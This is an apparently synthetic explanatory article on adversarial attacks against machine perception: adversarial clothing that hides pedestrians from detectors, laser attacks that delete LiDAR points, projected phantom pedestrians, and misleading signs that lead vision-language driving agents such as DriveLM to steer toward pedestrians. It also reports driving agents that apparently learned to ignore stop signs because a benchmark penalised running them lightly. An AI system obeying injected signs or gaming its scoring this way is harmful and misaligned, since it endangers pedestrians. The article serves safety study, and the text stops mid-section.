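# Attacks on machine perception that lead AI systems to harmful ethical misjudgments

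## How can a false perception produce a wrong ethical decision?

Machine perception is the part of a computer system that turns sensor data into a description of a scene, such as "person, ten metres ahead". Driverless cars, drones, age checks and medical software all act on such descriptions. An attack on perception falsifies the description without changing the rules the system applies to it. An attacker alters a road sign, a piece of clothing or an image file, and the system misdescribes the scene. It then does what would have been right if the description were true.

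A perception error can wrong someone when it concerns a morally relevant feature, meaning a fact that changes how one ought to treat someone, such as the fact that they are a person, a child, injured, or a civilian. Most perception errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, don't wrong anyone. A decision that wrongs or endangers someone is an ethical misjudgment, whether the system misperceived the scene or perceived it correctly and judged badly.

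### From sensor to action

A camera records a scene as a grid of numbers. A perception model, now nearly always a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples), turns the grid into a list of objects. In a vehicle, this model is usually an object detector, which outputs a box around each object, a label for what the object is and, in many designs, a confidence score (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). A planner then applies rules to the list, and a controller works the brakes and the steering. Errors pass from one stage to the next and tend to grow. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes the usual sequence as a misclassified object, flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and then a dangerous action.

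A small perception error can lead to a wrong decision even when the ethical rule is unchanged. Suppose a car's detector keeps every box that scores above 0.5 and discards the rest. It gives a pedestrian 0.82 and puts her box on a list, and the rule "yield to people" makes the car brake. If someone alters the scene so that the same pedestrian scores 0.41, the detector discards her box. The planner then finds no person on the list and keeps the car's speed. An engineer who checks the rule afterwards will find that it works, because it applies only to people on the list.

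Much of the trouble comes from the threshold. A small fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would have lost the pedestrian, even though a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would have changed nothing. The score of 0.41 still carried some information, but the planner never received it. Engineers could lower the threshold to 0.4 and keep this box, but the system would then put more boxes around things that are not people and brake unnecessarily more often. The example also leaves out that real vehicles track objects from frame to frame and compare several sensors, so one lost box may not cause a collision.

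A sound rule can produce a harmful decision when perception is false, even without an attacker. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. After a collision, Cruise's software had the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. According to the recall report Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed. Cruise says the car classified the frontal impact as a side impact, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her along. Pulling over is sensible after a side impact but terrible when a person is on the ground in front of the car, and the software could distinguish the two cases only by the classification.

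Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, distinguish two ways an attacker can cause a false perception. A physical attack changes the object itself or interferes with the way the camera forms its image, and a digital attack changes the pixels afterwards. Physical attacks are harder because the alteration has to survive changes of distance, angle and light, and the camera's own processing. It also has to be plain enough for the camera to pick up, which makes it difficult to hide from people. A high success rate on image files is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a street.

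### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The formal version adds a limit on the alteration. Write *x* for the original image, *f*(*x*) for the model's correct output on it and δ for the change. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. Without a limit the definition would be trivial, since anyone can change a model's answer by swapping the picture for another one. For an adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern in one part of the scene, the limit applies to the area and the pattern inside it can be as loud as the attacker likes. For a detector, *f*(*x*) is the whole list of boxes, and the output has changed as soon as one pedestrian drops off it.

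*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the definition in this form and shows how badly ordinary networks do by it. In a common benchmark of small photographs, colour values run from 0 to 255 and no value may change by more than 8, which people often fail to notice. One standard network labelled 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of photographs on which no permitted change produces an error, was 0%. Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the model and counting the failures, so any published figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within the limit can succeed, would remove that doubt.

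Such attacks are older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first known instances to 1988 and the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks. One of these groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Physical attacks followed from 2016, first with printed images and soon against face recognition and traffic signs.

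Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried. When they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, constructed for that particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Tests with fog, dirt or grainy images are therefore a poor guide to how a system will hold up against someone trying to fool it.

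### Why trained models have this weakness

Researchers have not settled why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this to the largely linear way in which networks add up evidence. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values and each value can change by up to ε, the score can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of pixels, so many changes that are each too small to see can shift the score a lot when they all push it in the same direction. Random noise has much less effect because its changes mostly cancel out.

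*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises another explanation, which is that models rely on patterns that predict the right label on ordinary images but do not survive small changes. A person would never use such patterns and mostly cannot see them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue instead that the weakness arises because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Features therefore have to share neurons, and an attacker can disturb one feature by changing unrelated features that overlap with it. The two explanations may be connected. Training a network on adversarial examples makes it drop fragile patterns, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* argues that this leaves the network with fewer features to represent, so they overlap less. On an artificial dataset where the researchers had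 decided beforehand which patterns were fragile, the network dropped exactly those patterns. It is unclear whether the patterns in real photographs can be divided so clearly.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They collected images that a network assigns to a class such as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many independent directions these images vary in. For small images with 3,072 values each, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Most of what the network confidently classifies as a cat looks like noise to a person, and the "cat" region fills so much of the space of possible images that any picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model of such a region, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region grew from few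 dimensions to all of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better. This is only a correlation, and the sampling started from random noise, which may account for some of the spread. Even so, it is consistent with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which presents vulnerability to small changes as normal for one standard design of image network, rather than the result of one bad training run.

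The explanations share the point that training rewards a model for correct answers on its training images but does little to constrain its answers on unusual images that differ only slightly from them. An attacker can deliberately create such images, even though no camera would produce them by chance.

### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access that ordinary users have, and treat white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know a model's design but not its trained values.

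Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack made against one model also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues found this early on, when they built adversarial examples for each of six small digit-recognition models and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and transfer was poor for many pairs. Twelve years later, transfer also works against commercial products. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images using only publicly available image models, then showed them to commercial vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The targets included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, whose makers have since released newer models. In two of the study's settings,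 success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to low-level visual representations that different models share.

### Missed, replaced or overridden

A morally relevant feature can fail to govern a decision in three ways. The perception model's output can omit the feature, as in the made-up example. The output can contain something else in its place. Or the output can describe the feature correctly, but the decision isn't based on it.

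*TOG* (2020), a study of attacks on the object detectors of its day, gives examples of missed and mislabeled objects using a single photograph of a person riding a bicycle. After one alteration, the detector found neither the person nor the bicycle. After another, it labeled the person a dog and the bicycle a horse, and after a third, it labeled both as a bus with at least 95% confidence. If a detector misses a person, the planner has no information about them, whereas the harm from mislabeling a person depends on how the system's rules treat the substitute. A car will presumably brake for a bus too, but a weapon programmed to spare civilians could attack one it mistakes for a soldier. Attackers can also make a detector report objects that do not exist, which matters wherever a false detection leads to action against someone.

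Mistaking a person for something else can contribute to harm even when the system keeps track of her, as in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never predicted her path correctly or slowed down for her. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Nobody had attacked the car, and misclassification was only part of the cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber's design did not allow emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it.

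Overriding a feature that the system still perceives is a newer problem, because it requires a model that can read. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to test DriveLM, a driving system that answers questions about a scene in words before it picks an action. In one scene with pedestrians on the crossing, DriveLM chose to brake. With a misleading sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians but chose to turn left, where people were crossing, and gave the traffic signal as its reason.

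An investigator has to examine the system's intermediate output, not just the crash, to tell the failures apart. The distinction also determines which repairs can help. Improving the rule "yield to people" would not have saved the pedestrian who scored 0.41, and sharper perception would not have helped the pedestrians on DriveLM's crossing.

### Deceiving a model and persuading it

A model under a perception attack follows its developer's rules but applies them to a situation that does not exist. This differs from a jailbreak, in which someone words a request so that the model abandons those rules. Zhang and colleagues stress this difference, and begin their analysis by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. They conclude that training a model to refuse harmful requests is irrelevant as a defence against perception attacks, because the model does not perceive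 anything it should refuse.

The overridden feature is a borderline case of false perception, because Burbano and colleagues class their signs as a form of prompt injection, the smuggling of instructions into material that a model processes. But when they tested a small robotic vehicle with a printed sign, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a crash, then treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to go. The model's stated reasons suggest that it still aimed to avoid a crash and that the sign gave it false evidence about how to do so, though those reasons may not be what actually produced its choice.

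The word "misjudgment" suits a vision-language model like this better than most of the systems under attack, because the model at least produces something that looks like weighing reasons. A detector with a threshold and a braking rule doesn't weigh reasons and has no concept of a person's worth. Any ethical thought behind its behavior came from the people who decided that the car should yield. Its decision is a misjudgment only in the loose sense that somebody is harmed as a result. A pedestrian suffers the same injury whether the software reasoned badly about her safety or only compared a score of 0.41 with a threshold of 0.5. The difference matters to whoever assigns responsibility afterwards, who will have to look past the machine to the attacker, the engineers and the company that put it on the road.

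## How can a person be hidden from a machine's sensors?

The made-up pedestrian in the previous section disappeared because her score fell from 0.82 to 0.41. A real detector computes such a score in several steps, starting with far more boxes than there are objects. YOLOv2, a 2017 detector that attack studies still use, divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). That makes 845 boxes for an image 416 pixels square. Each box gets an objectness score, for how likely it is to contain any object, and a class score for each kind of object.

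According to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the detector then usually multiplies the two scores into a confidence score and discards every box that falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same person, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily, a step called non-maximum suppression.

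Because confidence is the product of the two scores, a large enough fall in either one removes the person's box. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a person has an objectness score of 0.9 and a class score of 0.9. The confidence is 0.81, so the detector keeps the box. If the objectness score drops to 0.5, the confidence falls to 0.45 and the detector discards the box, even though the class score for "person" hasn't changed. The attacker has to do this to every box around the person, because if only the best box is removed, a neighbouring box that the detector would otherwise have deleted can replace it. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, give a related reason why attacks that work in controlled settings do worse in practice: the stages that an attack leaves alone can make up for the one it disrupts.

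### Whom detectors miss without any attack

Detectors also miss people when nobody interferes, and they miss children far more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets, in which two annotators had labelled people's apparent age and gender. In the latest version of the paper, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and all eight did worse on children. The relative gap was widest in the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, while PRNet, the worst of the eight, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. At night, the averages rose to 63% of children and 38% of adults.

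Size probably explains much of this, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors are generally bad at small objects. The sample included only 591 children and 19,524 adults, so the exact figures for children are less certain, but the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so detectors presumably do even worse on a child half hidden by a parked car.

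The same study found no significant difference by skin tone overall. The detectors missed 30.2% of lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of darker-skinned people. Three of the eight detectors showed a significant gap, and all three missed lighter-skinned people more often. These figures come from a single US dataset with 789 darker-skinned people, too few to rule out a modest gap in either direction. The detectors missed men and women at similar rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

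If detected children score closer to the detection threshold, they should be easier to hide than the adults in most demonstrations. This is a guess, because the clothing studies below don't report results by age.

### From a printed patch to clothing

Thys and colleagues carried out the first physical attack on person detection, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in build, posture and dress. Thys and colleagues designed an adversarial patch for a person to hold in front of their body. When they pasted it into test photographs, YOLOv2's recall, the share of people it finds, fell from 100% to 26%. The starting figure was 100% by definition, because they counted as people whatever YOLOv2 had found in the unaltered photographs. A patch of random noise,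 which is a better comparison, reduced recall only to 87%. They also filmed a printed version and thought it worked "quite well", but published no count. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which first picks out regions that might contain an object and then classifies them.

A pattern printed on clothing has to keep working as the cloth folds and moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, modelled how a shirt deforms and then filmed people walking in the printed result. With people and places not used to design the pattern, the attack succeeded 59% of the time against YOLOv2 and 48% against Faster R-CNN. Outdoors the rate was 47%, compared with 17% for the pattern of Thys and colleagues on the same kind of shirt. Success rates were about ten percentage points lower in physical tests than in digital ones. Hu,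 Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, covered whole garments, so the attack still worked when the wearer turned around. They conceded that it transferred poorly between detectors.

### Clothing against newer detectors

*AdvReal* (2025) extended the tests to eight detectors, the newest being YOLOv12. The attack was white-box for YOLOv2 and black-box for the other seven. On computer-rendered people 1 to 4 metres from the camera, at random angles, the clothing defeated YOLOv2 in 89% of images. Its success rate against the black-box detectors ranged from 51% on Faster R-CNN to 78% on YOLOv3, and was 70% on YOLOv12. Plain white clothes made the detectors fail in at most 6% of images. The 70% comes from the rendered images, although the abstract presents it as a physical-world result.

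In the physical distance tests, people wore the printed clothing 2, 3 and 4 metres from a camera connected to YOLOv5. Five versions of the clothing, each designed for a different detector, hid the wearer in 81% to 100% of photographs in good light and 34% to 100% in poor light. Each percentage is based on about 37 photographs. Separate 360-degree tests showed that the clothing worked less well when the wearer stood side-on. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers four metres in about half a second, so these figures don't show whether it would detect someone in time to brake.

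*AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested longer distances because its targets were roadside surveillance systems. The researchers mounted a camera 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, where they filmed people from 5 to 30 metres away at downward angles of about 10 to 45 degrees. YOLOv5 failed on 392 of 525 real photographs of people in the adversarial clothing, or 75%, and its mean confidence fell from 84% to 39%. In ten videos, the detector almost always found people in ordinary clothes. It found people in the adversarial clothing 9% of the time when they stood still. When they walked, which is the more relevant case for anyone crossing a road, it found them 36% of the time, because moving limbs cover parts of the pattern.

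It is hard to say how well this clothing transfers to detectors it wasn't designed for. A version designed for YOLOv2 succeeded against that detector in 90% of simulated cases. YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 missed 36% and 33% of the people wearing it, and YOLOv12 missed only 8%. Huang and colleagues report inconsistent results for Faster R-CNN, with 79% in one comparison and at most 30% in another. When they retested the *AdvReal* clothing on YOLOv12, the detector missed 7% of people, whereas *AdvReal* reports 70%. Both papers come from Beihang University in Beijing and concern the same published patterns. The tenfold difference suggests that a transfer rate depends as much on the test images as on the clothing.

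Whether tracking people from frame to frame helps depends on how the system does it. Huang and colleagues tried four trackers. ByteTrack, which links a detector's boxes across frames, lost its target in 8% of cases with ordinary clothes and 89% with the adversarial ones. SiamRPN++, which needs no detector and compares each frame with a fixed template of the person taken from the first frame, lost its target in 5% and 6% of cases, respectively.

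They also tested Sparse4D-v3, a newer detector that combines several cameras over time. It failed in 36% of cases without any attack, 66% with their pattern, and 65% with the much older T-shirt pattern. Several years of refinement had therefore made the attack almost no more effective on this detector.

Drone cameras usually view people from steeper angles than street cameras do. In simulation, Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time at angles up to 60 degrees, but only about 57% of the time from nearly overhead, where the head and shoulders block the view of the torso. They recommend mounting cameras at more than 45 degrees, which seems too low given their own results. In a separate simulation at 60 degrees, one version of the pattern succeeded in 42% of images on a sunny day and 79% on a clear night. Without the pattern, the detector failed in 6% of images on the sunny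 day and 31% on the clear night. Those simulated cameras were 8 to 12 metres away. Drones often fly higher, where a person shrinks to a few pixels and both the pattern and the person become harder to make out.

### When is a person really hidden?

Most of these success rates use a generous definition of success. *AdvReal* and *AdvSerial* both count an attack as successful if the detector's confidence falls below 0.5 or if its box fits the person badly. The usual measure of fit is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, and anything below 0.5 counts as a miss. Cao, Zhang and colleagues point out that a patch often splits one good box into several small ones, or leaves a box around only the upper body. A car would still brake if it detected only the upper body, even though the attack can count as a success.

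They therefore propose a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only when no box touches the person. Their own attack, designed to do well on this measure, succeeded at most 52% of the time on unfamiliar detectors and 54% on unfamiliar datasets. Their measure is looser in one respect, because a photograph of a crowd counts as a success if a single person in it goes undetected. They also found that patches designed on images of about 600 pixels do poorly on driving datasets, whose images are 1,200 pixels or larger.

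Average precision, another common measure, has the same defect, since extra boxes lower it even when the detector has found everyone. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third, SSD. Average precision across all kinds of object was 32% with this patch and 57% with a plain grey one. The patch made the detector less accurate, but these figures don't show how many people it hid, and the paper reports its physical tests only as pictures, without counts.

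The objection also applies to the figures measured without an attack. Li, Chen and colleagues used the same one-half rule, so some of the children they counted as missed may have had a poorly fitting box around them.

### Event cameras and infrared

Instead of recording ordinary frames, each pixel in an event camera registers changes in brightness within microseconds. This speed makes the sensor attractive for vehicles, because a car at 60 km/h moves half a metre in the 30 milliseconds between a normal camera's frames. In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) made the first physical attack on pedestrian detectors that use event cameras. They had white-box access to one model, RVT, and did not test whether the attack transferred to others.

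In rendered scenes, the test clothing hid people in 63% of sequences, compared with 1% to 5% for plain or random patterns. The researchers then filmed people with a fixed camera at an unstated distance. Indoors, the detector missed the wearer in 74% of sequences, compared with 0% to 4% for two sets of ordinary clothes. Outdoors, it missed the wearer in 46% of sequences, but the researchers give no outdoor figure for ordinary clothes.

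All of these numbers are for a confidence threshold of 0.25. At 0.1 the indoor figure falls to 38%, and at 0.01 to 2%. The clothing lowers the person's confidence score but not to zero, so a lower threshold detects most of the people but also produces more false alarms. RVT also performed poorly before the attack. Its average precision indoors on people in ordinary clothes was below 20%, possibly because it was trained on road scenes.

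Thermal infrared cameras detect heat, so a pattern that relies on printed colours should have little effect on them. Lin and colleagues nevertheless cite three attacks on thermal person detectors, published between 2021 and 2023, one of which uses clothing meant to work from several angles. A fourth attack, from 2023, targets the near-infrared cameras used to monitor buildings at night. Lin and colleagues consider both kinds of sensor understudied compared with ordinary cameras.

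### Removing a pedestrian from LiDAR

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses, times their echoes and builds a cloud of points that marks the surfaces around it. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone at the roadside with a laser can make the sensor discard genuine echoes from a chosen direction. People can't see the laser's light, and the attacker doesn't need to know which detection model the car runs.

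In one test, a pedestrian walked past a stationary vehicle, 4 metres in front of its sensor. All of the pedestrian's points vanished from the sensor's data inside the affected zone and reappeared outside it. The zone covered up to about 45 degrees of the sensor's view in controlled conditions, and it shrank with distance and in daylight. The attack also removed most of an obstacle's points from the data of a sensor on a slowly moving car.

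Many vehicles combine LiDAR with cameras, but the camera may not make up for missing LiDAR points. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three such systems on 100 pedestrians from real driving recordings, 6 to 28 metres away, whom a LiDAR detector had found with high confidence. They deleted the LiDAR points by computer to imitate the attack. The three systems detected 73%, 80% and 63% of the pedestrians before the deletion, and 4%, 3% and none afterwards.

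The pedestrians were still visible in the camera images. The system that fell to zero, part of the open-source driving software Autoware, confirms an obstacle only if the camera's box and the LiDAR's box overlap by at least half, so when one sensor misses a pedestrian, the system discards the other's detection. A system that accepted a detection from either sensor would still have detected the pedestrians, but it would also have reacted to every false alarm from both. This engineering choice has a moral side because it determines whether the system errs towards needless braking or towards missing people.

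These experiments used an older spinning LiDAR sensor. The study did not cover solid-state LiDAR, which has no spinning parts and was still under development for cars at the time, so the study's figures shouldn't be applied to vehicles that use it.

A pedestrian whom a stranger removes from a LiDAR's data has not agreed to be hidden and has no way of noticing. People who dress to evade a surveillance camera do so by choice, and they mostly endanger themselves if a car then fails to detect them. Clothing could also harm an unsuspecting wearer if a pattern that prevents detection reached the shops by accident, and Lin and colleagues suggest that manufacturers avoid such patterns.

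### Pedestrians who aren't there

The reverse attack makes a system detect a person where there is none. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues briefly projected flat images, including ones of pedestrians and road signs, into a vehicle's surroundings. Driver-assistance systems treated the images as real obstacles, according to *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a similar trick to face recognition. The detection is partly right, since there is a picture of a person in front of the camera, but the system fails to register that the picture has no depth.

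Making a car stop for a phantom can still endanger people, even though nobody is there. *bAdvertisement*, a 2022 study of road signs concealed in printed advertisements, lists a collision caused by sudden braking as one result an attacker might want from a phantom. This would put the passengers and whoever is driving behind them at risk.

*Ghost Attack* concludes that sensors become easier to deceive as their resolution rises, unless they also have proper defences. That is plausible for a camera, which captures a projected face or figure in more convincing detail. A sensor that measures distance should expose a flat image, since it would detect a wall or an empty road where the person seems to stand. But distance sensors can also be fooled. In attacks that Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues describe as forerunners of their own, researchers used lasers to add up to 200 false points to a LiDAR's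 data, enough to create an obstacle just ahead of the car.

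## Do attacks on perception change what a vehicle does?

Attacks that fool a detector on single images often leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. A driving system tracks objects over time and usually combines several sensors, so it may still brake for a pedestrian the detector misses in half the images. An attack changes the driving only if the error lasts long enough and comes at the wrong moment. Researchers can check this with a closed-loop test, in which the model's decisions move the vehicle and so change what its sensors record next.

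### Tracking and braking

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) explains that a tracker starts following an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. In the settings the paper took from Apollo, driving software by the Chinese company Baidu, the tracker needs four detections to start following an object and six misses to drop it.

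Tracking objects across frames protects well against an attack that hides a pedestrian in 50% of frames, but poorly against one that hides her in 90%. Suppose that a tracker drops an object after ten misses in a row and that misses are independent. The probability that the detector misses her in ten given consecutive frames is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, at the higher miss rate and about 0.001 at the lower. But two seconds of video at 20 frames per second contain 31 overlapping stretches of ten frames, and the tracker drops her if any one of them consists entirely of misses. The chance of that is about 94% at the higher miss rate and under 2% at the lower.

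In practice, misses are correlated from frame to frame. A car at 30 mph moves only about 67 centimetres between two such frames, so the pattern looks nearly the same in both, and whatever caused a miss in the first will probably cause one in the second. Misses and detections therefore both come in long runs. The average miss rate is a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on where along the road those runs fall.

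The critical stretch is the one in which the car has to start braking. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

*d* = *s r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 *f*),

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it reacts, and the second is the distance it needs to brake. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. If an attack hides a pedestrian until the car is 35 metres away, the car can still stop on the dry road but not on the wet one.

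Other sensors can also compensate when the camera misses an object, unless the system discards objects that only one sensor detects, as Autoware did in the LiDAR tests described earlier.

### Stop signs and T-shirts in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested five published attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed the printed signs outdoors at distances of 4 to 45 metres, measured how often each detector found them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames on average. The car never overran the stop line in ten runs at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph), because the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

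Even the 45% figure overstates how well the attacks work. The highest average, 71%, was for an attack on YOLOv2, but that average counts distances beyond 20 metres as near-perfect success, even though YOLOv2 could not detect an unaltered stop sign from that far away either. Between 5 and 10 metres, where YOLOv2 always detected the unaltered sign, the attack hid it in only 10% of frames.

When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for tracking and braking, the car overran the line in about 70% of runs. The earlier attacks had therefore failed partly because they weren't designed with those systems in mind. The car's settings also mattered. In a separate test with Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs when the car braked gently and in none when it braked hard.

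The simulated car failed more often with pedestrians than with stop signs. It hit people wearing the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues, described in the previous section, in 47% of runs, and people wearing a redesigned shirt in 82%. Collisions with the original shirt rose from 2 of 30 runs at 25 mph to 24 of 30 at 35 mph. The comparison includes no collision rate for people in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may have happened without the attack. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each five-metre band of distance, whereas a real pattern would probably cause long runs of misses.

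### Cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the same research group (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on real cars. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. On the roof of a car park, they drove the cars at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, which usually mark residential or school areas where children may be crossing. The attacker had no access to the cars' software, so every attack had to transfer from publicly available AI models.

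Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two worked every time, both on one car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. No attack hid the speed limit sign from any car. The researchers measured whether the car displayed the sign to the driver when it should, not whether the car slowed down or stopped.

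Three of the four cars turned out to remember signs. After the researchers showed a sign for one second and took it away, these cars still registered it a minute later and forgot it only on driving past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment of the approach, whereas one who wants to plant a false sign has to succeed only once. If the approach has *m* such moments and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*, independently, the chances are

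hiding: *xᵐ*, planting: 1 − (1 − *x*)*ᵐ*.

For *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and planting succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not try planting false signs in front of the four cars, so the 97% is only a calculation.

The researchers regard memory as a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car fooled had it. Memory also offers less protection to people than to signs, because people move. A car that remembered a pedestrian's position for a minute would soon be wrong about it.

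Published tests since then have mostly used simulators or small test vehicles, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. It also cites work by Sato and colleagues, who showed that patches on the road surface can make an automated lane-centring system steer the vehicle out of its lane before the driver has time to react.

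### Closed-loop tests of driving agents

Many newer driving systems are end-to-end agents, which use one large model to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands, instead of passing a list of objects to a separate planner. They can be tested on recorded drives. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised the rate of dangerous near-collisions in paths planned by an agent called DiffusionDrive from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patch never made the agent plan to leave the road or drive the wrong way. In a recorded drive, though, a bad decision doesn't change the next image, so the agent can't recover or make things worse.

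*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on SimLingo, an AI driving agent, while it controlled a car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Simulated pedestrians wore a pattern that makes a detector report a stop sign. A run counted as a success only if the car came to a full stop while SimLingo was reporting a stop sign and not a pedestrian. The attack never succeeded in ten runs with one pedestrian, nor with two who stood still. With two who walked alongside the car, it succeeded in 5 of 10 runs.

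The controls make that result look weaker. Two walking pedestrians stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs when their shirts showed the same picture without the adversarial alteration, and in 1 of 10 when their shirts were plain. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and one could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.14), and the difference between five and three certainly could. The experiment supports the claim that a misleading image has more effect when it stays in view, but it gives little evidence that the adversarial alteration was needed.

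The agent's descriptions of the scene are more worrying than the stops. The agent reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when the two walkers wore plain shirts, but only 1.6 times with the adversarial pattern and 0.9 times with the ordinary picture. These omissions happened to make the car more cautious. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues measured only stops, so we don't know whether the car would have yielded if a walker had stepped into the road.

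They chose SimLingo because it was the only one of 27 available agents that behaved properly at stop signs. They suspect that the others learned to ignore stop signs because the penalty for running them is small in CARLA's public ranking. These agents are research models, and a result in CARLA may not hold for a commercial robotaxi.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured a driving score instead of a single event. The score is the percentage of the route the agent completes, multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. They tested two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one simulated 1.1-kilometre route in dense traffic. The attacks blurred the camera images, added false objects to them or covered them with the coloured stripes that electromagnetic interference can cause. All other sensors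 worked normally.

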